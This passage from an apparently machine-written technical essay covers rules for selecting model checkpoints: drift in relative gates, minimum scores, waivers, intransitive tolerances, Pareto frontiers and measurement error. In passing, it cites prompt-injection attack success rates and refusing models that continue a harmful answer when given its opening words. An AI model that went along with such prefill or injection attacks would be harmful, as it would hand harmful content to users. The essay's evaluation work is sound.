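TensorFlow lets a developer use the latest approved model as the baseline, which makes this kind of drift possible. The sample code avoids it in practice by allowing accuracy to fall by no more than one ten-billionth. MLflow, another tool for testing and managing machine-learning models, has a stricter option, which requires a candidate to beat the baseline by a set amount. This prevents downward drift on the measured score, but if that score is instruction adherence, it would also block a release that greatly improved capability and left adherence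 unchanged. A model that already follows 99.5% of instructions could never meet a required gain of one percentage point.

Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no more than negligibly worse than the standard one. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this cycle with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard.

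A relative gate also depends on a comparison that can reveal differences. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. A test of easy instructions would have a similar effect on a relative gate, because good and mediocre models would both follow nearly all of them.

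*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, not only on its latest head-to-head result. A developer could similarly keep one released model as a permanent reference and limit the total loss relative to it. The developer would need to store the old weights and retest them whenever the test changes.

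Adding a fixed gate is simpler. With fixed minimums of 82 and 85 as well as the two-point margin, C can still ship in the first round. But the next round's minimums are 82 and 85 instead of 81 and 84, and they can't fall any further.

Relative gates can also rise. If A ships and the margin is one point, the next round's minimums are 87 and 89, which the old production model would fail. Later releases can still lose A's gains one point at a time unless the developer raises the fixed gates too.

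### Two limits for refusals

A checkpoint could refuse every harmful request but also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The developer therefore needs both a minimum for the share of harmful requests refused and a maximum for the share of harmless ones refused.

In Anthropic's coding-agent test, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would all pass a single gate of 90 on the average of two percentages, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of permitted requests helped with. If a developer instead required at least 90% for refusals and 95% for help, only Mythos 5 would pass. Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.55% of permitted requests, and Opus 4.8 missed the 95% minimum by 0.16 points. With minimums of 95% for refusals and 94% for help, Opus 4.8 would pass and Mythos 5 would fail, because it refused only 90.25% of harmful requests. The developer still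 has to decide which error is worse, but separate minimums make that decision explicit.

A model can stay within an upper and a lower limit on its overall refusal rate and still refuse the wrong requests. If half the test requests are harmful, a perfect model refuses 50% of all requests, but so does a model that picks half of them at random to refuse.

A range is suitable when neither more nor less of a behaviour is better. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues accepted only checkpoints whose sycophancy rate was within two points of a reference model's, and chose the closest. A developer could limit changes in average answer length in the same way, since customers may have built their products around the current length.

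### When nothing passes

Gates can reject every candidate. If A did not exist and the margin were one point, B, C and D would all fail. The simplest response is to ship nothing. Users would keep the production model's instruction adherence of 85 and refusal correctness of 88 but go without B's nine extra points of capability.

Keeping the production model is harder to justify when it also fails the gates. With fixed gates at 86 and 89, it would miss both by a point. Replacing it with B, C or D would not help, since all three are worse on those two scores, but the developer would be serving a model it had just judged inadequate. The developer would need to decide separately whether to restrict that model or add other safeguards. Before a first release there is no model to keep, so if every candidate fails, the release is delayed.

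Retraining is another option, and a failed gate at least shows which score needs work. Anthropic, for example, traced part of the problem with its early Claude Opus 4 snapshots to a missing dataset. But retraining takes time and money, and each new batch of candidates increases the chance that one passes by luck.

The developer can also write a fallback into the rule before testing begins. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* does this for its robot models, each of which should stop performing one prohibited task and keep its other skills. The rule normally requires at most 10% success at the prohibited task and a loss of at most ten points on the retained tasks. It then ranks checkpoints by success at the retained tasks, with ties going to the earlier checkpoint. It has two fallbacks:

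1. If no checkpoint meets both limits, ignore the limit on retained tasks and apply the same ranking to those that meet the limit on the prohibited task.
2. If no checkpoint meets that limit either, pick the one with the lowest success at the prohibited task and use the same ranking to break ties.

The order of the fallbacks shows that the researchers would give up useful skills before they would accept the prohibited behaviour. However, the last step always produces a checkpoint, even if the robot still performs the prohibited task most of the time. That makes sense in a study that has to report a result for every method. A developer deciding on a release would do better to end the list with "keep the production model".

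The researchers needed the fallback for a rival method, which trained the robot to return to a home position. For three of the four prohibited tasks in one group, none of the rival method's checkpoints met both limits, while every checkpoint chosen for the researchers' own method met both on all four. The rival method's chosen checkpoints succeeded at retained tasks 77.2% of the time on average, compared with 94.2% for the original model, a fall of 17 points when the rule normally allows ten.

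The study also shows that a checkpoint can pass a gate and still fail under conditions the gate didn't test. For selection, the researchers ran each task from the beginning in ten starting states, so the 10% limit allowed one success in ten. Later they let the original model start a prohibited task and handed control to the selected checkpoint partway through. The rival method's checkpoint had never turned on the stove when starting from the beginning, but it did so every time it took over mid-task. The study's own method did much better, but in one case it still completed the prohibited task 27.5% of the time.

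Language models have a similar weakness. The study cites earlier work in which models that normally refused harmful requests continued a harmful answer when given its opening words. A developer who tests refusals only on requests without such an opening could easily miss this.

### Setting and waiving minimums

Drug regulators set margins by a more explicit method than most developers could copy, but developers can still apply its logic. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises guidance from US and European regulators, under which a trial should use the narrower of two margins. The first aims to preserve part of the standard treatment's known effect, typically at least half. The second is the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable given the new drug's other advantages.

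Suppose post-training raised a model's refusal correctness from 70 to 88. A rule that preserves half of that gain would allow a loss of nine points. If the developer's customers would accept a loss of only two points, the margin should be two. The loss users can accept is a better basis for the margin than the candidates' scores, which show only what margin would be convenient this time.

Narrow margins require large tests, because detecting a one-point loss takes many more test requests than detecting a ten-point loss. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. A developer with a small refusal test faces the same temptation to set a wide margin.

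The developer should fix the minimums before seeing the results, as with weights. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, used a fixed procedure to avoid hand-picking a checkpoint. It tested all checkpoints of a given model on the same questions, generated separately from the training questions, and selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. That rule uses only one score, but the same approach would work for a set of gates.

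A waiver can undo all of this. If a manager waives the minimum of 81 for B because it gained nine points of capability, the developer is in effect using a compensatory rule with an unwritten exchange rate. Some waivers will be justified, for instance when the test is faulty. Whoever grants them should not be responsible for the launch date or the benchmark results, and should record the score, the minimum and the reason. TensorFlow's validation output already provides much of that record by listing each failed check with the limit and the measured value.

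A waiver also affects later releases if the gates are set relative to the production model. Once B is in production, a one-point margin puts the next minimum for instruction adherence at 79. The developer can prevent this by continuing to set the gates relative to the last model that passed without a waiver.

### Ordered rules

An ordered, or lexicographic, rule compares checkpoints on the most important score first and uses the next score only to break ties. If instruction adherence comes first, checkpoint A wins with 88. It would also beat a checkpoint that scored 87.9 on instruction adherence and 95 on capability.

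Exact ties are rare on large tests, so the lower-ranked scores rarely affect the choice. The four scores in the example can be ordered in 24 ways, but only A and B can win. A wins whenever instruction adherence or refusal correctness comes first, and B wins whenever capability or win rate does. A strict order therefore works best when the first score has only a few possible values or when the lower scores are meant only as tie-breakers.

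Developers can make the rule less strict by treating near-ties as ties. If they accept any checkpoint within five points of the best instruction adherence score, A and C qualify, and C wins on capability. With a tolerance of eight points, B also qualifies and wins on capability. The tolerance works like a gate, except that the cutoff depends on the best candidate's score.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, explains why such a tolerance is appealing. He imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer hires the applicant with the higher score if two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. Benchmark scores are also noisy, so it seems sensible not to let a half-point difference in instruction adherence decide a release.

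### Tolerances that go round in circles

Problems arise when the developer applies the tolerance to pairs of checkpoints instead of measuring each checkpoint against the best one. For example, a developer might be comparing three checkpoints with a five-point tolerance on instruction adherence.

| | Instruction adherence | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 88 | 70 |
| Y | 84 | 73 |
| Z | 80 | 76 |

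X and Y are four points apart on instruction adherence, so the rule compares them on capability, and Y beats X. Y and Z are also four points apart, and Z beats Y. But X and Z are eight points apart, more than the tolerance, so X beats Z on instruction adherence. Every checkpoint loses to one of the others. The original example has the same problem, since C beats A, B beats C and A beats B.

In a cycle, the order of the comparisons decides the winner. A training script that saves X, Y and Z in turn and keeps the "best so far" would end with Z, which is eight points below X on the score the developer considers most important. If the script compared Y with Z first, it would end with X, and if it compared X with Z first, it would end with Y. Baseline drift works the same way over a longer period, with each release close enough to the last one to pass while the total loss keeps growing.

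Tversky found that people could fall into such cycles without noticing. He asked 36 students to choose between pairs of college applicants, and told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He then retested the 15 whose choices seemed to follow a tolerance rule, using applicants designed to expose it. About 31% of their sets of three choices were circular, compared with the 20% he expected from random variation in consistent preferences. None of the students realised their choices were circular, and a few firmly denied it. When he explained the rule to one student, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

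Psychologists still disagree about how common this is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence was lacking. Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data together with four replications and found that a model that predicts circular preferences fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions. This debate doesn't affect a written selection rule, where the cycle follows from the arithmetic.

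A rule that gives each checkpoint its own total, as a weighted scorecard does, can't produce a cycle. If Y's total is higher than X's and Z's is higher than Y's, then Z's must be higher than X's. But a scorecard can produce a cycle if the developer ignores small differences when comparing two checkpoints. Suppose the developer adds up the differences on three equally weighted scores but counts any difference under two points as zero.

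| | Instruction adherence | Refusal correctness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Q | 88.5 | 88.5 | 72 |
| R | 87 | 87 | 74 |

Q beats P because only its two-point gain in capability counts, and R beats Q for the same reason. Between P and R, all three differences count. R is four points ahead on capability but six points behind on the other two scores combined, so P beats R. Tversky proved that, with three or more scores, a rule that compares options score by score and adds up the differences avoids all cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. The rule is then a weighted scorecard again.

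The developer can fix an ordered rule by measuring the tolerance from the best score in the pool. Among X, Y and Z, the highest instruction adherence is 88, so the minimum is 83. X and Y qualify, and Y wins on capability whatever the order of comparison. The developer has to score every candidate before using the rule to discard any.

This makes the result depend on the pool again. With A present, the minimum is 83 and C wins. Without A, the highest instruction adherence is C's 83, so the minimum falls to 78 and B wins. A's influence is easier to defend than D's was under min-max rescaling, because A shows that an instruction adherence of 88 is achievable. But a candidate that scored 95 on instruction adherence and only 40 on capability would win, because no other checkpoint would be within five points of its instruction adherence.

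A minimum capability score would exclude that candidate before the developer looked for the best instruction adherence. Measuring the tolerance from the production model would also remove that candidate's influence on the others, but the developer would need to reconsider the size of the tolerance. A five-point tolerance puts the cutoff at 83 when measured from the best candidate, which selects C, and at 80 when measured from the production model, which selects B.

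## Pareto-frontier selection and the second step it needs

A developer can discard some checkpoints without choosing any weights or minimums. One checkpoint dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. A developer who wants high scores has no reason to ship a dominated checkpoint. The checkpoints that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier.

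To find the frontier, the developer compares every pair of candidates and crosses out any checkpoint that another one dominates. Even 20 candidates make only 190 pairs, so the calculation is trivial. In the invented example, B beats D by a point on every score, so the developer drops D. A has the highest instruction adherence and refusal correctness, and B has the highest capability and win rate, so both stay on the frontier. C also stays because it beats A on capability and B on adherence.

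A also dominates the production model, because the two tie on win rate and A is better on the other three scores. Without A, the production model would be on the frontier with B and C, and dominance alone would not be enough to decide whether to replace it.

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) handle ties differently. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, they discard a model only if another beats it on every score, so the tie on win rate would keep the production model on the frontier alongside A. They argue that a user who cares only about the tied score has no reason to reject either model on performance, so the user may choose based on cost or availability. A developer could similarly keep the production model for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as customers having built products around it.

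### Waste and trade-offs

Dominance depends only on which of two scores is better, so a developer can count failures instead of successes, or stretch a scale, without changing the frontier. Adding or removing D also doesn't change which of the other candidates are on the frontier, although it changed the winner under min-max rescaling.

The Pareto frontier excludes checkpoints like D, which another candidate beats on every score, but it doesn't determine how much of one score to give up for a gain in another. Any checkpoint that leads outright on one score is on the frontier, however bad its other scores are. The extreme checkpoint with a capability score of 95 and an instruction adherence score of 65 would qualify. A checkpoint that refused every request would also qualify if the developer scored the two refusal errors separately and no other candidate refused all the harmful requests.

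A tiny lead on one score is enough to keep a checkpoint on the frontier. If D's refusal correctness were 84.1 instead of 83, D would stay on it, even though it would still trail B by a point on the other three scores.

Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is the right choice. Steinle criticises a team that presented its intrusion-detection model as more dependable than its rivals. The model performed best, but several others were less complex, and the team argued that its own was simple enough. The model is more dependable only for someone who values performance more than simplicity, and a team could argue in the same way for almost any model on a frontier.

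### How many checkpoints remain

The frontier rarely contains just one checkpoint. The table shows the average number on it if the scores are random, independent and free of ties.

| Candidates | 2 scores | 3 scores | 4 scores | 5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 16.9 | 23.7 |

These figures come from a short argument. Rank the checkpoints by capability. The one in place *k* can be dominated only by the *k* − 1 checkpoints above it. With two scores, it stays on the frontier if it has the best second score among the top *k*, and the chance of that is 1/*k*. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

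*E*(*n*, 2) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

which is 3.6 for 20 checkpoints. With three scores, the checkpoint in place *k* stays if it is on the frontier of the top *k* for the other two scores. On average *E*(*k*, 2) of those *k* checkpoints are, so its chance is *E*(*k*, 2)/*k*. The same step works for any number of scores *d*:

*E*(*n*, *d*) = *E*(1, *d* − 1)/1 + *E*(2, *d* − 1)/2 + … + *E*(*n*, *d* − 1)/*n*

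With four scores, the developer can expect to discard only nine of 20 checkpoints. Splitting refusal correctness into separate scores for its two types of error raises the number of scores to five, and the developer can then expect to discard only about six.

Real scores are not independent. If two scores rank the checkpoints in the same order, only the top checkpoint is on the frontier, but if they rank them in opposite orders, all 20 are. Between these extremes, *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) found that the frontier shrinks in artificial problems as the correlation between scores rises.

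A pool may include early checkpoints from a training run that are worse than later ones on every score, and dominance removes these easily. It may also include late checkpoints that gain capability by losing adherence, which are harder to separate. In the example, capability and adherence are almost perfectly opposed, and three of the four checkpoints remain.

The number of scores matters at least as much. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) used artificial problems with 2 to 20 scores. Under 5% of all possible solutions were on the frontier with two scores, about half with seven and more than 99% with 20. If a developer treats 20 benchmarks as separate scores, dominance may therefore exclude almost no checkpoints.

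### Frontiers of finished models

Steinle compared his method, which draws random weights, with Pareto selection on two published collections of test results. TrustLLM covers 21 models and groups its detailed scores into six qualities, such as safety, privacy and robustness. DecodingTrust covers eight models and scores them on eight qualities.

| Collection | How he combined the detailed scores | Models on the frontier |
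|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | Averages | 11 of 21 |
| TrustLLM | Random weights | 12 of 21 |
| TrustLLM | Pareto selection | 21 of 21 |
| DecodingTrust | Already combined | 7 of 8 |

No configuration narrowed the choice to one model. On DecodingTrust, Pareto selection removed only Alpaca, an early open model. On TrustLLM, the result depended heavily on the level of detail. Pareto selection removed ten models when Steinle first averaged the detailed scores into six qualities, but none when he used it at both levels.

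Shan and colleagues found much smaller frontiers in votes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Their main dataset ran to July 2025. They sorted the votes into five request categories and kept 35 models, with at least one decisive vote between every pair in every category. A model's score in a category was its average win rate against the other 34.

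On code, mathematics and instruction following, three of the 35 models remained on the Pareto frontier: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok 3. If the three scores were independent, about nine would remain on average, which suggests that the same models tended to do well in every category.

When the researchers replaced instruction following with general requests, only Gemini 2.5 Pro remained on the frontier. It must therefore have led in general requests, code and mathematics, and the other two models were on the larger frontier only because they at least matched it on instruction following. A developer who left out instruction following would have seen no trade-off between the models.

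All of these are preference scores, even the one for instruction following, because nobody counted how many instructions each model obeyed.

The frontier also depended on how the researchers treated undecided votes. More than a quarter of the votes on the 35 models were ties or judgements that both answers were bad, and the main analysis left them out. The same three models remained on the frontier across all five categories. Counting each undecided vote as half a win for both sides added a fourth model, MiniMax-M1. A statistical model of the undecided votes also added MiniMax-M1 but removed ChatGPT-4o.

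Shan and colleagues designed their method to find the frontier with fewer comparisons. It tests models against random opponents, stops testing those whose status is clear and uses the remaining comparisons for close cases. To confirm the five-category frontier at 95% confidence, it needed 86.8 million comparisons on average, against 1.4 billion for a version that kept testing every model. The dataset held only 73,135 usable votes, so the method drew the same votes repeatedly. It could therefore confirm which models were on the frontier of the recorded votes, but not which would be on the frontier with a new group of voters.

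### Checkpoints that no weights can select

C is on the frontier, but no weighted scorecard can rank it first, because the midpoint between A and B beats it on every score. Research on multi-objective optimisation, such as *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012), uses "supported" for frontier solutions that a weighted sum can find, so C is unsupported.

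The reason is easier to see as two steps from A to B.

| Step | Capability | Win rate | Instruction adherence | Refusal correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to C | +3 | +3 | −5 | −4 |
| From C to B | +5 | +5 | −3 | −2 |

Moving from A to C loses nine points of controllability and gains six points of capability and win rate. Moving from C to B loses only five more and gains another ten. If a point of each score is worth the same throughout, as it is in a weighted sum, anyone who accepts the first trade should also accept the second, because its terms are better.

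Whether this counts against C or against weighted sums depends on whether a developer can get the midpoint's scores in practice. The midpoint is not a checkpoint, so a developer who ships one model can't choose it. The developer could send each request at random to A or B, which would give the midpoint's scores on average. But a customer who needs at least 82% instruction adherence would get a model that falls short of it on half of all requests. Averaging the weights of A and B would produce a new checkpoint, but its scores might be far from the average of theirs, and it would need its own tests.

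C is the right choice if losses become more serious as a score falls. If adherence below 82 makes a model unusable for many customers, the three-point drop from C to B is a serious loss, and C may be the most capable checkpoint those customers can use. Gates at 82 and 85 select C for this reason. A developer without such a limit has little reason to pick C, since falling between A and B isn't a merit in itself. The weighted sum is at fault only when the developer's real preferences have a threshold or curve that fixed weights can't express.

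Steinle tested up to 100 million random sets of weights, and only five of the 11 TrustLLM models on the frontier and four of the seven from DecodingTrust ever came first. He concluded that the frontier is a poor standard because only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour the frontier models that never came first. He also expected that every model on the frontier would win with enough samples.

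That expectation is wrong for unsupported models. In his DecodingTrust table, the average of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's scores is higher than the score of Vicuna, another open model, on all eight qualities. Vicuna is on the frontier, but it would never win, however many samples were drawn. Its absence from the winners shows that no user with fixed exchange rates would choose it, but other users might.

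Counting first places can also overlook a model that does well overall. Baidu's Ernie came second of the 21 models when Steinle averaged all the TrustLLM scores, but it never won when he drew random weights for both the detailed scores and the six qualities. He acknowledges that his method may work against models that often finish second.

### Requiring an improvement on every score

A developer can use dominance as a complete decision rule by shipping only a checkpoint that dominates the production model. In the example, only A does. The rule is a relative gate with no margin on any score, plus a requirement that at least one score rises. It rejects B and C without weighting the scores, but it also rejects a checkpoint that gains 20 points of capability and loses a tenth of a point of adherence.

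Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, applied a rule of this kind to the two refusal errors. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and changed the safety instruction in its prompt rather than its weights. The instruction told the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. They used an optimisation method to adjust the instruction, or text added to it, so that it would affect the model strongly on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones. The candidates were therefore saved versions of an instruction rather than checkpoints, but the selection problem is the same.

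With the original instruction, the model answered about 14% of harmful requests and refused about 20% of harmless ones. The researchers tried four ways of adjusting the instruction, each with 16 settings for balancing the two errors. They kept every saved version that lowered both error rates on a selection set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then retested those versions on a separate set of the same size.

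| Method | Versions that reduced both errors | Still did so on the separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the whole instruction numerically | 11 | 10 |
| Adding text chosen without regard to readability | 11 | 10 |
| Adding readable text | 65 | 31 |
| Adding a numerical suffix to the fixed instruction | 0 | – |

In the last row, every version that reduced harmful answers also increased refusals of harmless requests, so none qualified. The researchers instead tested the ten versions that came closest, allowing these refusals to rise by at most 1.5 percentage points on the selection set.

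On the separate set, all ten reduced harmful answers by a statistically significant amount. Over-refusal rose by 1.05 to 1.89 points, which was not statistically significant. The version that Dherin and colleagues call the best trade-off answered 9.13% of harmful requests and refused 20.92% of harmless ones. Its rate of harmful answers was 4.7 points lower than with the original instruction, and its over-refusal rate was 1.3 points higher.

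Many developers would accept those terms, but dominance cannot justify them. The researchers allowed one error to rise by 1.5 points, which replaced the requirement to improve both errors with a relative gate on that one. A developer should set that allowance, like any gate, before seeing the candidates.

### Choosing from the frontier

When the Pareto frontier contains more than one checkpoint, the developer needs a second step. If that step is the obvious one, adding up raw scores with positive weights, then finding the frontier first doesn't change which checkpoint is chosen, because a dominated checkpoint never has the highest total.

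The frontier matters if the developer uses min-max rescaling, because removing dominated checkpoints first prevents D from changing whether A or B wins. But an unwanted checkpoint that nothing dominates, such as one with high capability and terrible adherence, can still change the winner.

A formula other than a weighted sum can choose C. One option is to calculate how far each checkpoint falls below the pool's best score on each measure, then pick the checkpoint whose largest shortfall is smallest.

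| | Capability | Win rate | Instruction adherence | Refusal correctness | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

C wins because it isn't far behind on anything. But the best scores depend on which checkpoints are in the pool. Adding the extreme checkpoint, which scores 95 on capability and 70 on win rate, changes the largest shortfall to 25 for A, 17 for B and 22 for C, so B wins. The developer could avoid this by setting targets in advance.

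Developers who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. Suppose they all accept that the two controllability scores together should get between 55% and 70% of the weight, and that the two scores in each pair should be weighted equally. A wins throughout that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If the range were 45% to 60%, it would include the crossover at about 53%, and they would have to narrow it or find another reason to choose between A and B.

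Steinle's random weights can represent a region by favouring one score without fixing its weight. When the weights favoured none of the six TrustLLM qualities, GPT-4 won 44.8% of the samples. When he raised the average weight on privacy from one sixth to two sevenths, a Llama 2 model took the lead with 44.0%. At an average weight of two thirds, it won 99.3%. A developer could use such a test to find how strong a preference must be to settle the choice.

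A set of minimum scores can also define the preferred region. Minimums of 82 and 85 leave checkpoints A and C, and the developer then only has to decide whether three more points of capability and three more of win rate are worth losing five points of adherence and four of refusal correctness.

That question is small enough for people to judge. They can read the answers to prompts that A got right and C got wrong, and check whether the extra failures are missed word counts or harmful answers. Scores alone can't show that difference. The method works less well on a large frontier. A pool of 20 checkpoints with four scores is expected to leave 11 on the frontier, which makes 55 pairs to discuss. Steinle also argues that informal reasoning becomes exceedingly difficult with more than three or four conflicting qualities.

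A team that picks a checkpoint by judgement is still trading one score against another at an unstated rate, so it should record what it gave up, what it gained and why. It could also compare that record with its next decision.

### Filter, frontier and tie-break

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, combine minimum scores, a frontier and a formula in one procedure. It selects responses for training, not checkpoints, but the steps could apply to either. When a tool-using model fails a task, the same model proposes several corrected attempts. Automatic checks then score each attempt on security, usefulness, avoidance of over-refusal and valid use of tools, and the procedure selects from them as follows:

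1. Discard attempts that miss a minimum on usefulness, avoidance of over-refusal or valid use of tools.
2. Keep the attempts that no other remaining attempt dominates on the four scores.
3. Rank those by a weighted sum minus a penalty for the largest weighted shortfall.

If each score *z* runs from 0 to 1, the ranking formula is

total = Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − λ · max[*w*ᵢ(1 − *z*ᵢ)]

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty stops an attempt from winning on one excellent score while it fails badly on another.

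The first step sets no minimum for security. Its filter is meant to remove attempts that look safe only because they refuse a legitimate task, and an insecure attempt can pass it. A developer using this procedure to choose releases would probably also want a minimum score for refusing harmful requests.

In the example, gates at 82 and 85 leave A and C, and neither dominates the other. With equal weights and scores out of 100, A's total is 74.5 − 12.5λ and C's is 73.75 − 11.75λ, so A wins if λ is below 1 and C wins if it is above 1. The penalty favours C because both checkpoints fall furthest short on win rate, where A scores 50 and C scores 53. Like the maximin rule, the penalty is meant to catch serious weaknesses, but here it lowers the totals of checkpoints that are roughly on par with the production model. Measuring win rate against a realistic target instead of 100 would help with this.

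Yin and colleagues tested the frontier step by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. Without it, attacks that hid malicious instructions in the model's tasks succeeded 58.6% of the time rather than 54.0%. That version also completed 33.2% of its legitimate tasks under attack rather than 39.2%, and complied with 20.3% of harmful requests rather than 12.5%.

Those gains may not carry over to choosing a release. The training procedure can keep several attempts for each failure, and the frontier step removes dominated attempts from that set. A developer needs only one checkpoint, and the one with the highest total under this formula is never dominated if all the weights are positive. The formula would therefore pick the same checkpoint with or without the frontier step.

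The order of the first two steps matters only for some gates. If every gate is a minimum on a score that the frontier also uses, any checkpoint that dominates a passing one must pass too, and either order gives the same result. But suppose B fails a gate on repetitive answers, and repetitiveness is not one of the four scores. If the developer finds the frontier first, they drop D because B dominates it, then drop B at the gate. Applying the gate first removes B and leaves D as a candidate.

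## Measurement error and choosing among many checkpoints

The examples so far treat every score as exact, but each score comes from a limited set of prompts, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different result. Some of the choices between A, B and C depend on gaps of a point or less, which chance alone could easily produce.

### How far off a score can be

Suppose a checkpoint would correctly handle a share *p* of all requests of a certain kind, and the developer tests it on a random sample of *n*. Each result counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so it has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

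standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a checkpoint's true refusal correctness is 84, its score on a 400-prompt test has a standard error of 1.83 points. A gate at 85 is about half a standard error higher, so the checkpoint passes about 29% of the time. A checkpoint whose true score is 86 fails about 28% of the time. These figures use a normal approximation; the exact binomial figures are 32% and 26%, because a score of exactly 85 passes.

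The more checkpoints are tested, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. If five checkpoints each have a true score of 84 and a 29% chance of passing, and their measurement errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82%.

But developers usually test every candidate on the same prompts, so the errors aren't independent. If the 400 prompts happen to be easy, all five checkpoints score too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. If the errors were identical, the chance would be 29%, the same as for one checkpoint.

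Larger tests help slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. Suppose the developer wants a checkpoint truly at 85 to pass no more than 5% of the time and one truly at 86 to pass 80% of the time. The one-point gap must then equal about 2.49 standard errors (1.645 for the first condition and 0.842 for the second), which requires

*n* ≈ 2.49² × 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 7,500 prompts

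This formula covers only the error from the choice of prompts. Unreliable marking adds more, as Xu and colleagues found when they compared late checkpoints of their image-and-text model. They repeatedly scored random subsets of 500 to 800 requests and counted how often the order of two checkpoints reversed. With images that included unreadable text, 32.5% of the orderings reversed. After they removed images too degraded to judge, 11.2% did.

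The consistency of first place also depended on the judging method. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.38 when the judge model scored answers separately, 0.82 when it ranked them side by side and 0.89 after a final round of pairwise comparisons. These figures measure repeatability, not accuracy, since a judge that always preferred longer answers would also be consistent. The subsets overlapped, so results on entirely new requests would probably vary more.

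Xu and colleagues also estimated how confident a developer can be that A beats B. They resampled the test results many times and calculated the share of resamples in which A came out ahead. They sent pairs near 50% for closer comparison and, if the result was still unclear, to people.

### The winner's curse

The highest of several measured scores is usually too high. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true refusal correctness of 85. The one with the most favorable measurement error will score highest. If the errors are independent, the largest of the ten averages about 1.5 standard errors. With 400 prompts that is 2.7 points, so the winner will score nearly 88 on average. The best of 40 equal checkpoints will score nearly 89.

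This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. It is weaker when candidates are scored on the same prompts, because a shared error gives none of them an advantage. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten scores about 1.1 standard errors too high. The effect is also weaker when one checkpoint is far better than the rest. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are especially prone to it because they are often nearly equal.

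*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured the effect on 75 fine-tuning runs, each with between 10 and 31 checkpoints. The researchers split the test questions in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the run's final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used for selection but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain came from picking and measuring on the same questions.

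The researchers also measured how much it helps to use more questions when choosing a checkpoint. In 60 runs on math questions, going from 32 questions to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate questions by 0.32 points. In 12 runs on commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 raised accuracy by 0.87 points.

Even with the larger sets, the researchers could not show that choosing the most accurate checkpoint beat keeping the last one. The estimated gain was 0.01 points in mathematics (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35) and 0.09 points on commonsense questions (−0.06 to +0.22). Yet the best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points in measured accuracy. Choosing a checkpoint by the probability it gave to held-out answers did 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one.

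The final checkpoint was therefore a reasonable default in these runs, although an early one appeared to do better with Xu and colleagues' judge. The fine-tuning study measured only accuracy after training on small datasets. A final checkpoint could match the others on mathematics and still be worse at refusals.

The choice of selection rule can also change which training method seems best. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared four ways of deciding where a model should branch into alternative solutions during reinforcement learning. It covered mathematics and code on three models, which made 24 training runs. The researchers tested the models every 20 steps and reported each run's checkpoint with the best average score. They then recomputed the results under two other rules:

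- For each benchmark, report the score of whichever checkpoint did best on it.
- Report the checkpoint at a fixed training step, the same for all the runs being compared.

One of the two new methods had the best mathematics average on all three models under every rule, so the main result held. Several leads of less than a point depended on the rule. On one model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 in mathematics at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step. Some of that drop could be a real decline late in training rather than luck.

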